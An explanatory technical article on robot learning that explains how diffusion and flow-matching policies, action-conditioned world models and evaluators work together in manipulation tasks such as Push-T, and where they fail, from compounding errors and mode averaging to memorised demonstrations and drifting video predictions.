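# Learned World Models for Robot Control: How Diffusion Policies, Predictive Models and Evaluators Combine, and How They Fail

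## The robot's control loop and its learned parts

In robot learning, a robot's behaviour comes from recorded data rather than from rules an engineer writes by hand. In manipulation, the handling of objects by a robot arm, the software may have three learned parts. The policy maps what the robot observes to what it does next. The world model predicts what the robot would observe after a proposed series of movements. The evaluator scores a movement or its predicted result. A robot can run on a policy alone. The other two parts let the software compare several movements before the arm makes any of them, but each is another network that can be wrong.

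A robot operates in a control loop, a cycle in which it reads its cameras and joint sensors, chooses a movement, carries it out and then takes new readings.

### Pushing a T-shaped block

Push-T is a small manipulation task that researchers use to compare methods. A T-shaped block lies on a table at a random position and angle, and the arm must push it until it covers a fixed target of the same shape. The arm ends in a round tip, so it can move the block only by pressing on its edge. A push through the middle slides the block, while a push near the end of a bar turns it. Covering the target exactly takes small corrections from several sides.

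Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, ran the task on a UR5, a commercial robot arm. In each pass through the loop, the software takes the latest camera images, and the policy uses them to generate an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions produced all at once. Each action is a pair of coordinates for the next place on the table the tip should go. The arm carries out part of the chunk, then the software takes new images and the policy generates a new chunk from the current positions of the block and the arm. The policy issues 10 commands per second, and a simple routine interpolates between them so that the arm receives 125 per second. In the real-world experiments, generating a chunk took about a tenth of a second on one graphics card.

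Three settings determine the timing of such a loop: how many recent observations the policy takes in, how many future actions it outputs, and how many of those actions the arm executes before the policy runs again. *Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling* (Qi, Yin et al., 2025), which adds a world model and an evaluator to a policy of this kind, uses 2, 16 and 9 for these settings.

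The policy learns from human demonstrations. For the real Push-T task, operators steered the arm through 136 successful pushes while the software recorded images and commands. Training cuts such recordings into short clips, each pairing an observation with the actions that followed it, and adjusts a network until it reproduces those actions from the observation. This supervised learning on expert demonstrations is called behaviour cloning. The network receives no information about the task's purpose and copies whatever the operators did, including their pauses. Chi and colleagues found that older policies, which output one action at a time, often copied the pauses too closely and got stuck.

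A rollout is one run of a policy from a starting state, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that end in success, which researchers define for each task. Chi and colleagues measured the overlap between block and target at the end of the run (the area the two share, divided by the area they cover together) and counted a run as successful if its overlap was at least that of the worst human demonstration. By that standard their policy succeeded 95% of the time, with an average overlap of 0.80 against 0.84 for the human operators. The best versions of two earlier kinds of policy succeeded 20% and 0% of the time. In the simulated version of the task, the score is the best overlap at any moment of the run, so a policy that pushed the block onto the target and then knocked it away would score well in simulation but fail in the real-world test.

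The sample is also small. Chi and colleagues report the earlier policies' failures out of 20 runs, and a 95% success rate over 20 runs means one failure. The usual 95% confidence interval for 19 successes in 20 runs extends down to a true success rate of about 75%. That is still far above the earlier policies, but 20 runs are too few to estimate closely how often the arm would fail in a month of work. Real-robot results in this field often come from samples of this size or smaller.

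### Open loop, closed loop and unfamiliar situations

An open-loop controller carries out a plan without taking new readings, while a closed-loop controller keeps measuring and revises the plan as it goes. Action chunks mix the two. The arm runs open loop during a chunk, so nothing that happens to the block in that time can change the movement. The loop closes when the policy receives new images.

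Choosing how long to run between observations involves a trade-off. With very short chunks, successive decisions can conflict. For example, if the arm can go round the block to the left or to the right, a policy that chooses afresh at every step may switch back and forth between the two. The arm reacts late if the chunks are very long. Chi and colleagues tried different lengths in simulation and found that executing 8 actions before running the policy again was best for most tasks. At 10 commands per second, the arm would move for 0.8 seconds without new information.

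The closed loop let the policy correct for disturbances. When an experimenter moved the block while the arm was making its final corrections, the policy's next action chunks had the arm push it back from the opposite side. In another run, the experimenter moved the block after the arm had finished pushing and was on its way to its resting place. The arm turned round and pushed the block back onto the target, although no demonstration had shown this.

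A closed loop helps only if the policy generates sensible actions from the new observation, which depends on the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a robot meets in use and those in its training data. A situation outside that data is out of distribution. The shift can be present from the start, for example when an object is new or a camera has been moved. It can also build up during a run, and behaviour cloning is particularly vulnerable to this. A small error puts the block or the arm somewhere slightly unusual, where the demonstrations offer less guidance, so the next action is a little worse and takes the arm further from the situations in the demonstrations. Qi and colleagues say cloned policies are often brittle in use because errors compound in this way.

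Chi and colleagues saw both sudden and gradual trouble in harder tasks with two arms. When the task was to turn the crank of an egg beater, the policy succeeded in 55% of 20 trials, and one of the main causes of failure was that the beater started outside the range of positions seen in training. When the task was to unroll a mat, the policy sometimes missed its first grasp and then repeated the same failed movement, even though the loop was closed and it kept receiving new images. A policy can therefore cope with some situations that nobody demonstrated, as it did when it recovered the T block, but it does not do so reliably.

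### Three questions

Each learned part corresponds to a question that a person might ask before making a move.

The policy proposes actions the robot could take. When the arm can approach a block from either side, there is more than one good way to push it. A policy that generates action chunks from random noise, such as a diffusion policy, can take the same image and produce a push from the left on one run and from the right on the next.

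The world model takes the current observation and one proposed chunk, and predicts the observations that would follow. The prediction can be images of the block sliding and turning, or just a list of coordinates.

The evaluator estimates how good a predicted outcome would be. For Push-T, it may be a small network that estimates from a predicted image how far the block still is from the target. For folding clothes, where distance to the goal is hard to define, Qi and colleagues trained a network to estimate how much of the job is done. A vision-language model, a network that accepts both images and text, can also serve as the evaluator. It receives the predicted images and a description of the task, then picks the most promising image.

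Given an observation *I*, the policy draws an action chunk *a* from *P*(*I*), the world model computes *W*(*I*, *a*), and the evaluator computes the score *R*(*W*(*I*, *a*)).

A policy that generates chunks of actions implicitly learns some of the system's dynamics, even without a separate world model. Chi and colleagues show this for the simplest case. Suppose the state *s* changes by the rule *s*′ = *As* + *Ba* + *w*, where *a* is the action, *w* is a random disturbance, and *A* and *B* are fixed matrices. Suppose also that the expert always applies *a* = −*Ks*. A policy that copies the expert one step at a time needs to learn only *K*. A policy that generates a chunk must also output the action for *n* steps ahead, and its best prediction is −*K*(*A* − *BK*)ⁿ*s*. Multiplying *s* by (*A* − *BK*)ⁿ gives a forecast of the state after *n* steps under the expert's control.

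The forecast is limited in two ways, however. First, the disturbances *w* average out to zero in it, so the later actions of a chunk, which run open loop, cannot respond to anything that goes wrong in the meantime. Second, *A* and *B* appear only in the combination *A* − *BK*, which depends on the expert's behaviour. A network that has learned this combination can forecast what follows if the expert's behaviour continues, but not what follows from some other action, so it cannot be used to compare two pushes.

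There are two main ways to use the three parts. One is model predictive control (MPC), which uses them while the robot is running. At each step, the controller takes candidate action sequences over a short horizon, predicts the result of each with a model, scores the results, and executes only the beginning of the best sequence. It then measures again and repeats the calculation, so prediction errors have little time to grow. MPC is older than the learned parts, and in its classical form engineers write both the model and the scoring rule.

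The other way is to use the model during training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version of the Dreamer algorithm. In Dreamer, an actor network proposes actions, a world model predicts their outcomes, and a critic network estimates the value of each outcome, which are the same three roles under other names. The actor practises on sequences that the world model generates. When the robot or game character acts in its real environment, the actor runs alone and does not compare alternatives. This makes each decision fast, but the algorithm does not check a proposed action against a prediction before acting.

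### Simulators and video generators

Long before learned world models, engineers predicted the results of actions with physics simulators, programs that compute motion from hand-written equations. To use a simulator on a real table, a robot must first give it a description of the scene. Finn and Levine (2016), in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, describe the usual steps for pushing a cup of coffee across a table. The software separates the scene into objects, fits a three-dimensional shape to each, estimates properties such as friction and the amount of liquid, runs the simulator and picks an action. An error at any step affects the later ones, and a slightly wrong friction value may lead the robot to push the cup too high and tip it.

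A learned world model can be trained without measuring objects' physical properties. Finn and Levine trained theirs on 50,000 random pushes by ten robot arms in bins holding hundreds of different objects. The data consisted of images, arm positions and commands, with no labels for mass or friction. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) also object that behaviour learned in a simulator does not adapt when the real world changes, whereas a learned model can keep training as the robot works.

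A learned world model does not guarantee physically possible predictions. A simulator with the wrong friction will slide a block too far, but the block will not vanish. A network trained on images is constrained only by the regularities in its data, so it could predict that the block vanishes. Real tasks have no perfect simulator to compare a learned model against, so researchers can only make this comparison in simulated tasks. In a simulated Push-T task with exact block positions, Qi and colleagues got an average overlap of 0.812 from the cloned policy alone, up to 0.934 when a learned world model helped choose among the policy's proposals, and 0.952 when the simulator replaced the learned model. The learned model came close to the simulator, but this was an easy case because it worked from exact coordinates instead of camera images.

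A world model for control must take the robot's proposed actions as input and change its prediction when they change. A video generator is different, although its output can look identical. Given a picture of the table and the sentence "push the T onto the target", it may produce a convincing video of the block arriving. That video doesn't help the robot choose between two pushes, because neither push was an input. The two kinds of model are technically similar, and one can convert a video generator into a world model. Qi and colleagues adapted a video model that originally accepted language to accept robot actions, so that they could compare it with their own model.

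### A short history

MPC with learned models first worked on problems that a few numbers can describe, such as helicopter flight and walking. Finn and Levine (2017) applied it to raw camera images. A user marked a point on an object and the place where it should go. The system sampled 40 action sequences, predicted where the point would end up under each, kept the best 10, and sampled again around those. After four rounds it began to move, replanning about every 200 milliseconds. On objects absent from the training data, it reduced the average distance to the goal from 5.1 pixels to 2.5 in images 64 pixels wide, compared with 3.2 for the best simple rule without a model. The improvement was modest, and Finn and Levine presented the work as an early step. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber drew on ideas Schmidhuber had published since 1990 and trained a game-playing controller entirely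 inside a learned model of the game. When they moved it to the real game, it survived for about 1,100 frames on average, above the 750 needed to count as solving the task. Some of their controllers learned to exploit errors in the model, and those failed in the real game.

The Dreamer line turned training inside a world model into a general method. Its second version moved to a world model with discrete internal codes, according to the survey *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025). Wu and colleagues ran this version on four physical robots, and a four-legged one learned to roll over, stand up and walk in an hour without a simulator. The third version, in 2023, handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Diffusion Policy appeared that year from the separate tradition of behaviour cloning. It has no explicit world model or evaluator, and it beat earlier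 cloning methods by an average of 46.9% across 15 tasks. Work in 2025 and 2026 combines the two traditions, often with world models built from video generation. The system of Qi and colleagues joins a diffusion policy to a diffusion model that predicts images. Its predictions are clearly closer to the real frames than those of the 2016 design, but it is slow, taking about 3 seconds per decision on the real robot. By September 2026 the subject had reached general news, with CNA's *How AI 'world models' are helping robots learn to adapt* (2026) presenting world models as a way for machines to anticipate changes around them.

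### Why a robot's mistakes are different

When the character in Ha and Schmidhuber's game died, the program started another round, but a robot's mistakes have physical consequences that someone has to deal with. In one of Finn and Levine's tests, the goal was to leave a can where it stood. The arm passed in front of the can and hid it from the camera, the software lost track of the can's position, and the arm then bumped into it. Bumping an empty can matters little, but the same sequence of events would be more serious with a full cup or a person's hand.

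Even ordinary training on a physical robot requires precautions that software doesn't. Wu and colleagues filtered the commands to their walking robot to protect its motors, and picked it up whenever it reached the end of the available floor. Chi and colleagues used a separate controller to keep two robot arms from colliding while they folded a shirt. Cameras are not always enough to prevent damage, either. When a human expert remotely controlled a robot using an egg beater without feeling the forces, all ten attempts failed, five because the robot pulled off the crank handle.

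The practical argument for world models is that a bad push does no damage if it happens only in a prediction. The argument holds only as far as the model predicts bad pushes correctly, and expert demonstrations contain few of them. Qi and colleagues found that a model trained on demonstrations alone had learned only what expert behaviour looks like, and they had to add recordings of random movement to get useful predictions about anything else. Random movement is easy to record with a plastic block, but nobody wants to collect such data on a real robot around fragile objects or people.

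## How a diffusion policy generates actions

A diffusion policy generates each action chunk by starting with random numbers and removing noise in steps until they form a movement. The method comes from image generation. Chi and colleagues adapted it for robots by making the network output actions instead of pixels and giving it the robot's current observation as an extra input.

### Training and sampling

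Each training example pairs an observation *I* with the chunk *a* that the expert carried out next. For Push-T, a chunk of 16 positions on the table is a list of 32 numbers. The training program picks an example and a noise level *k* at random, draws Gaussian noise ε of the size that belongs to that level, and adds it to the chunk. The network receives the observation, the noisy chunk and the level, and estimates the noise. The loss is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over many examples:

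*L* = ‖ε − ε_θ(*I*, *a* + ε, *k*)‖²

Here ε_θ is the network, with adjustable weights θ. Subtracting the estimated noise from the noisy chunk gives an estimate of the clean chunk, so engineers can also train the network to output the clean chunk directly.

When the robot is running, there is no expert chunk to start from. The policy draws pure noise *x*ₖ at the highest level and repeats this step until *k* reaches zero:

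*x*ₖ₋₁ = α(*x*ₖ − γ ε_θ(*I*, *x*ₖ, *k*) + η)

The factor γ sets how much of the estimated noise to remove, η is a small amount of fresh noise, and α is a number close to 1. All three follow a fixed schedule. Chi and colleagues used 100 noise levels in training and 100 denoising steps per chunk in simulation. On real robots they used DDIM, a faster sampler that skips noise levels. They report 10 DDIM steps in the main text but 16 in their list of settings. The network processes the images only once per chunk, because the observation stays the same during denoising.

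Before training, each position coordinate is rescaled so that the demonstrations span −1 to 1, and the sampler clips its predictions to that range. The policy therefore can't command a position outside the demonstrated range, although it can still command a wrong position within it.

### An obstacle with two ways round

Suppose the action is a single number, where −1 means the arm passes an obstacle on the left and +1 means it passes on the right. From the same observation, half the demonstrations go left and half go right. A regression network trained by least squares outputs the one action *â* that minimises ½(*â* − 1)² + ½(*â* + 1)² = *â*² + 1. The minimum is at *â* = 0, so the arm drives into the obstacle, which no demonstrator did. Roboticists call such data multimodal, meaning that it has separate clusters of valid actions, or modes. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*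 (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) calls this failure "mode averaging".

The denoising network also minimises a squared error, so its best output is also an average. But it has the noisy sample *x* as an input, and it averages only over the actions that could have produced that sample, weighted by how likely each is. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the probability that *x* came from a right-hand demonstration is 1/(1 + exp(−2*x*/σ²)). Averaging +1 and −1 with these weights gives the ideal denoiser:

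E[*a* | *x*] = tanh(*x*/σ²)

For *x* = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, the probability of a right-hand demonstration is 92% and the denoiser outputs tanh(1.2) = 0.83. If σ is 2 instead, the same *x* is almost uninformative about which demonstration it came from, and the denoiser outputs 0.07.

The table follows one sample that starts at 1.00. Each step removes half the estimated noise and adds no new noise, so α = 1, γ = ½ and η = 0 in the sampling formula.

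| Noise level σ | Sample *x* | Denoiser's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The sampler then takes the last output, 1.00, as the action. The outputs are close to the average at high noise and move to one side as the noise falls. A sample that starts at −1.00 follows the mirror image of this path and passes on the left. With no fresh noise, the sign of the starting value determines the side. A sample that starts at exactly 0 would stay at 0 and hit the obstacle, but a random draw is almost never exactly 0.

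Starting noise has a similar influence in full-size policies. *MOSS* (2026), which proposes steering a policy by choosing that noise, reports that different regions of the noise space lead to different behaviours, and that these regions separate gradually as the robot approaches the point where it must choose between them.

### Flow matching in vision-language-action models

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which engineers build on a model pretrained on images and text. Several of them generate actions by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion with simpler formulas. Training draws noise *z* and a time *t* between 0 and 1, and mixes the noise with the expert chunk along a straight line:

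*x* = *ta* + (1 − *t*)*z*

The velocity along this line from the noise *z* to the chunk *a* is constant and equals *a* − *z*. The network *v*_θ learns to estimate this velocity from the observation *I*, the mixture *x* and the time *t* by minimizing the loss ‖*v*_θ(*I*, *x*, *t*) − (*a* − *z*)‖². To generate a chunk, the policy draws *z* at random and sets *x* = *z*. It then deterministically follows the estimated velocity from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1 in steps of length *h*, replacing *x* by *x* + *h* *v*_θ(*I*, *x*, *t*) at each step.

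In the obstacle example, the ideal velocity at *t* = 0 is −*x*, which points toward the average of the two actions. A policy that covered the whole distance in one step would therefore always land on 0 and hit the obstacle. Starting from *z* = 1, two equal steps end at 0.76 and nine end at 1.00. Each step requires another run of the network. Nahim and colleagues say diffusion policies usually need 5 to 100 network evaluations per action, and present flow matching as a way to reduce that number.

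*π0* (2024) describes a VLA of 3.3 billion parameters, of which 300 million form an "action expert", a separate set of weights that handles the robot's movements. Training samples high noise levels more often than low ones. The later model in *π\*0.6* (2025) keeps flow matching, enlarges the action expert to 860 million parameters and outputs joint angles and gripper commands for each of 50 time steps per second.

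### Horizons and reaction time

The control loop has three timing settings: the observation horizon, the prediction horizon and the execution horizon. The controller discards any predicted actions beyond the execution horizon. These settings have changed little since 2023.

| System | Observations | Predicted | Executed | Denoising steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues, most simulated tasks | 2 | 16 | 8 | 100 |
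| Chi and colleagues, real Push-T | 2 | 16 | 6 | 16 |
| Chi and colleagues, simulated block pushing | 3 | 12 | 1 | 100 |
| Qi and colleagues | 2 | 16 | 9 | 100 |

*RoboMME* (2026), a benchmark for robot memory, also uses a diffusion policy with 16-action chunks and 100 steps as a baseline. Block pushing is the exception in the table. Its demonstrations came from a program that chose each action from the current state alone, which Chi and colleagues say is why its best settings were so different. They found that with human demonstrations and camera images, performance fell when the policy received a longer history, and that two observations were a good compromise for most tasks.

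Chunking makes the robot slower to react. With the real Push-T settings, the robot receives 10 commands per second, executes 6 actions from each chunk, and takes 0.1 seconds to generate a chunk. Suppose the arm waits for each chunk before it moves, and someone shifts the block just after the camera takes its image. The policy spends 0.1 seconds generating a chunk from the outdated image, and the arm spends 0.6 seconds executing it. The next chunk takes another 0.1 seconds to generate, so the arm first responds to the shift after about 0.8 seconds. The delay is much longer on slower set-ups. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured time of about 2.65 seconds to generate one chunk, and describes an arm that pauses between chunks.

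To remove the pauses, the robot can generate the next chunk while it is still executing the current one, as in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025). If generating takes *d* time steps, the first *d* actions of the new chunk arrive too late, and the robot executes *d* actions of the old chunk instead. At 50 commands per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds is five actions. The two chunks may not fit together, for example if the old one goes left round an obstacle and the new one goes right. The method therefore generates the new chunk so that it continues the old one, much as image software fills in a missing region to match its surroundings. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) gets a similar effect by training the network with the *d* old actions as an input. The arm then moves without stopping, but those *d* actions are still based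 on an old image. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) predicts that the problem will grow as engineers deploy larger VLAs and raise control frequencies.

### Do several ways of acting explain the success?

The obstacle example is the standard explanation for why diffusion policies beat older methods. Chi and colleagues call the ability to represent multimodal actions one of their policy's key advantages. In a Push-T position where the arm could go round the block on either side, their policy went left and right about equally often and stayed on one side throughout each run. Two older methods favoured one side, and a third failed to commit to either. In a simulated kitchen, where demonstrators had done four jobs in any order, the diffusion policy completed all four far more often than the earlier policies.

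However, the diffusion policy in these comparisons also had a different network from its rivals and generated longer chunks, so its higher scores don't show which difference mattered. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the network from that of the training method. It took networks developed for diffusion and flow policies and also trained them as plain regression policies, with the noise input fixed at zero. Across 28 simulated benchmarks, flow matching beat regression by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, which needed high precision, such as inserting one part into another. The choice of network made more difference than the choice between flow matching and regression. On Push-T, the usual illustration of multimodal behaviour, the two methods performed about equally well.

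Pan and colleagues then looked for the modes directly by drawing many actions from a trained flow policy at moments chosen to be ambiguous, such as when the arm stood on the symmetry axis of the T block. The samples formed a single cluster, and in Push-T they all went to the same side. They also tried replacing the sampled action with the mean of 64 samples, or with the action generated from zero noise. In the obstacle example, both would be close to 0. In the experiments, neither change lowered the score much. The score on Push-T was 0.97 with random noise, 0.97 with zero noise and 0.95 with the mean action. On Tool-Hang, a precise insertion task, the three scores were 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76.

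In another test, Pan and colleagues removed the human variation from the Tool-Hang data. They recorded new demonstrations from a trained policy running without randomness, so that each observation had exactly one correct action, and retrained both kinds of policy. Flow matching still scored higher, 0.72 to 0.64, so they are right to conclude that multimodality cannot account for its whole advantage. But the gap fell to 8 percentage points, from 20 with the human data (0.78 to 0.58). They grant that some hidden multimodality may remain in the human data, and on this task it could account for a good part of the difference.

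One explanation for the missing modes is the small number of demonstrations. A camera image has thousands of values, so with a few hundred demonstrations, the same image almost never appears with two conflicting actions. A network can learn to go left from one image and right from a slightly different one, even when trained with regression.

A policy with only two steps was built to test what does help on the precise tasks. The network first estimates the action from the observation alone. The program then multiplies the estimate by 0.9 and gives it back to the network, which outputs a corrected action. During training, the second step receives the expert's action mixed with a little noise, but at run time there is no randomness. On the hardest of four groups of tasks in LIBERO, a multi-task benchmark, this policy succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow matching and 78.0%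 for the better of two regression policies. With noise but no second step, the policy did no better than regression, and with a second step but no noise it did worse. In the obstacle example, both steps would output 0 and the arm would crash. Since the policy still matches flow matching on the benchmarks, there is good evidence that they seldom include situations like that one.

Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage to how the policies act after small errors have taken the robot away from the demonstrated states. All the policies had similar errors on held-out demonstrations, but in slightly disturbed states the two-step and flow policies produced actions closer to those experts had taken in similar states. Pan and colleagues do not know why correcting an action in several steps has this effect.

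Later work has mostly kept the standard explanation but narrowed it. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) also found little multimodality in standard simulated benchmarks, where regression was competitive. But in a physical robot task with two distinct solutions, the way a policy represented modes did matter. The paper also identifies a limit of diffusion and flow policies. In the obstacle example, the map from starting noise to action has to jump from −1 to +1 as the noise crosses zero. A smooth network can only approximate the jump, so it maps some starting values to actions in between, where the obstacle is. *MARS Policy* (2026) treats multiple options as important only in some phases of a task, and makes its policy random in those phases and nearly deterministic in the others.

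The obstacle example correctly shows what least squares does with conflicting demonstrations, and a robot with two good options may well need a policy that can represent both. But the example does not explain most of the published benchmark scores.

### Memorised actions

He and colleagues propose instead that a diffusion policy finds the training image most similar to the current one and replays the actions recorded with it. This is mathematically possible. For demonstrated chunks *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ with the same observation, the ideal denoiser outputs their weighted average, with the weight of chunk *a*ᵢ proportional to exp(−‖*x* − *a*ᵢ‖²/2σ²). As σ shrinks toward zero, the weight concentrates on the chunk nearest to *x*. Sampling can then end only on a demonstrated chunk, just as it could end only on −1 or +1 in the obstacle example. If each training image occurs only once in the data, the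 ideal denoiser can return only the chunk recorded with that image.

A real network only approximates this ideal, so how much it memorises has to be measured experimentally. According to *PAC-DP* (2026), image-generation networks memorise more when the dataset is small, the network is large and training is long. The image-based simulation policies of Chi and colleagues meet all three conditions, with around 200 demonstrations for a typical task, a denoising network of about 256 million parameters and 3,000 passes through the data.

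He et al. trained a policy to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, one for each cup position. They scored each generated action sequence by its similarity to the training sequences, so that 1 meant an exact replay and 0.5 meant a path halfway between the two nearest demonstrations. When the cup was placed between training positions, the policy closely followed one of the neighbouring demonstrations, whereas interpolation would have given scores near 0.5. When they replaced the fixed camera's image with a photograph of a cat or a dog, leaving the cup where it was, the policy still produced a training sequence. It tended to produce the same one or two sequences for unfamiliar images.

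They then built an explicit lookup table. A small network turns the current images and arm position into a code, and the program finds the closest code in the training data and replays the actions stored with it. On the trained cup positions, the table and the diffusion policy both succeeded every time. The table took about 0.009 seconds per query and used 45.5 megabytes of memory, while the diffusion policy took 2.65 seconds and used 5.3 gigabytes. The program can also output no action when the closest code is too far from the current one.

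The experiment favoured memorisation because it used one task, one demonstration per position and a large network. He and colleagues say the result may not carry over to larger datasets. In a toy problem, they trained their large network on points from a star-shaped curve. It reproduced its training points when it had 20 of them and traced the whole star when it had 100,000. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) finds the same dependence on data in policies trained on 1, 10 or 100 actions per training condition. At those conditions, all three policies produced actions very close to training actions, while fresh actions from the demonstrator almost never came that close. At new conditions, the policies trained on 10 or 100 actions were more accurate than the policy trained on one. With enough data, the one-action policy also became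 accurate, by generalising across conditions instead of repeating its training actions.

A policy that replays its training demonstrations can still be useful. It takes a new observation after each chunk of actions, so it can follow one demonstration for half a second, then switch to another, and reach a cup placed between the cup positions in those two demonstrations. However, the cup experiment is weak evidence about how a vision-language-action model (VLA) works if the VLA is trained on far more data.

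### What a sampled action leaves out

Pan and He disagree about the mechanism, but both found policies whose actions still resembled expert actions when the observation was unfamiliar. For example, the arm moves smoothly towards a plausible place even if the camera shows a dog. A person watching the arm, or a program that checks only its movement, would have little reason to suspect a problem.

The policy outputs a list of commands but does not predict what they will do to the block or the cup. The loss compares the policy's actions with the demonstrated ones, so a mistake that ruins the task adds no more to the loss than a harmless one of the same size.

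The policy also does not output a calibrated confidence that its action will succeed. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the actions given 90% confidence succeed. In the obstacle example, the denoiser computes a 92% probability that the noisy sample came from a right-hand demonstration. This probability describes what the demonstrators did, not the arm's chance of getting past the obstacle.

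Disagreement among several sampled chunks can be a misleading measure of the policy's uncertainty. At the obstacle, the samples disagree as much as possible, yet all are safe. When the cup-grasping policy was shown cat and dog pictures, it concentrated on one or two stored sequences, so its samples could agree closely even though the input was meaningless. The probability that the policy assigns to a chunk is no better a guide. Nahim and colleagues explain that this probability is hard to compute for a flow policy because the policy defines it only indirectly, through the whole path from noise to action. Even an exact value would measure how typical the chunk is of the demonstrations. If the policy proposes one push from the left and one from the right, its output does not show which will bring the block closer to the target.

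## How a world model predicts the results of actions

An action-conditioned world model predicts what each proposed push would do. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, define such a model as a probability distribution over the next observation, given all observations and actions so far:

*p*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ)

Here *x* combines the camera images with the robot's joint readings, and *a* is the action. The model is a distribution because the same push can have more than one result. For example, the images may not show how heavy a block is, and a block balanced on its edge may fall either way.

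### States, latent codes and images

The simplest world models predict a few numbers, such as the position and angle of the T block. For this version of Push-T, Qi and colleagues used a small feed-forward network, which was fast enough for them to compare 5,000 proposed chunks per decision. They compared at most 100 when the model had to predict images. On a real table, measuring positions and angles usually requires printed markers on the objects or a motion-capture system, and it is unclear which numbers would describe a crumpled shirt.

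Other models predict a latent code, a compressed description of the scene that an encoder network computes from the image. Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer uses a recurrent network for this. The network keeps a memory *h*, updates it from the last code *z* and the last action *a* by *h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁), and predicts the next code from *h*ₜ. It can therefore predict many steps ahead without producing an image. During training, a decoder must reconstruct the image from the memory and the code, so the two together must retain what the image showed.

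Joint-embedding models predict codes without reconstructing pixels. The encoder in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) learned from internet video by predicting the codes of hidden parts of a clip. *V-JEPA 2* then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter network to predict the next frame's code from an action and the preceding states. This second stage used fewer than 62 hours of robot video, according to *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026). *RoboJEPA* (2026) also keeps the encoder frozen but scales up the predictor. To plan, it encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted code is close to the goal's.

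It is hard to decide what a latent code should retain. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) illustrates this with artificial observations made of two numbers that respond to the action and 100 numbers of pure noise. When an encoder was trained only to reconstruct the observation, the next code was as hard to predict as the raw data. An encoder trained only for predictability kept the two useful numbers and lost nearly everything else. An encoder trained for both goals reconstructed the observation about as well as the first encoder, and its prediction error was nearly 50 times lower than the first encoder's.

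The unpredictable part of a robot's camera image may be a flickering reflection, which the code can safely omit. But Scardecchia and Yang also cite latent models that lost the orientation of the robot's hand in long predictions. No evaluator can recover that information once it is missing from the code.

Models that output images or video are the easiest to inspect, because a person or a vision-language model can look at the prediction. Most of them also work on latent codes internally, but their codes must hold enough detail for a decoder to rebuild the picture, so the models need a lot of computation. In Qi and colleagues' system, the image model takes up 90–95% of the running time.

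### Predicting a push one image at a time

That image model predicts a single step. It takes the four latest images and one action, and generates the next image:

*ô*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*o*ₜ₋₃, *o*ₜ₋₂, *o*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

To predict further ahead, the program drops the oldest image, adds the predicted one and runs the network again with the next action. From the fifth prediction on, all four input images are predictions.

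Each image starts as noise and becomes a picture in three denoising steps, so a chunk of 16 actions takes 48 runs of the denoising network. One step per image would take less computation, but it is sometimes too few. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024), which developed this network for video games, explains that a single step outputs the average of all possible next images. That was good enough for Breakout, where the ball's path is predictable. In Boxing, where the opponent's movements are unpredictable, a single step produced a blur between his possible positions. With three steps, the sampler could settle on one position, as the sampler in the obstacle example settled on one side.

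Qi and colleagues trained the model in two phases. In the first, the network learned to predict the next image from real ones. In the second, they ran the network repeatedly on its own predictions for the length of a chunk and compared the whole predicted sequence with the recording.

The second phase trains the network to dampen its earlier errors rather than amplify them. Suppose each prediction misplaces the block by 1 pixel, and an error already present in the input images is multiplied by *g* at every step. After *n* steps the error is 1 + *g* + *g*² + … + *g*ⁿ⁻¹ pixels. Over 16 steps that is 16 pixels if *g* = 1, 36 if *g* = 1.1 and 8 if *g* = 0.9. In the first phase the input images are always real, so *g* doesn't affect the loss, but in the second phase a higher *g* gives a higher loss.

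Larger video models have the same problem. In *Persistent Robot World Models*, Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) show a bowl dissolving into a blob within seconds when a model runs on its own output. They argue that more data of the same kind would not help, since recorded histories never contain the model's own mistakes. Instead, they have the model generate up to nine clips in a row from one real observation, then 16 alternative continuations from that point. Reinforcement learning shifts the model towards the continuations closest to the real recording. On held-out videos, the retrained model beat the original in about 98% of paired comparisons.

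Random noise also makes planning harder. If the program predicts the result of the left push from one noise sample and the right push from another, part of the difference between the predicted images comes from the noise. Qi and colleagues therefore replace the starting noise with zeros when the robot is running, so that the same images and action always give the same prediction and any difference between two predictions comes from the actions. One of their planning methods, which gradually adjusts an action in whatever direction raises the predicted score, failed with random noise because that direction kept changing.

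The zero-noise prediction is not always the most likely future, although they describe it that way. As in the obstacle example, starting from exactly 0 can produce an average of the possible outcomes, so a block that could fall to either side might appear half fallen in the predicted image. A single fixed prediction also doesn't show that the push could have turned out differently. A planner could capture different outcomes by drawing several noise samples and using the same set for every push, but the computation would increase in proportion to the number of samples.

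### Making a video model follow the robot

A pretrained video generator already produces plausible motion, light and shadow. Engineers turn it into a world model by adding an input for the robot's actions and continuing to train it on robot recordings.

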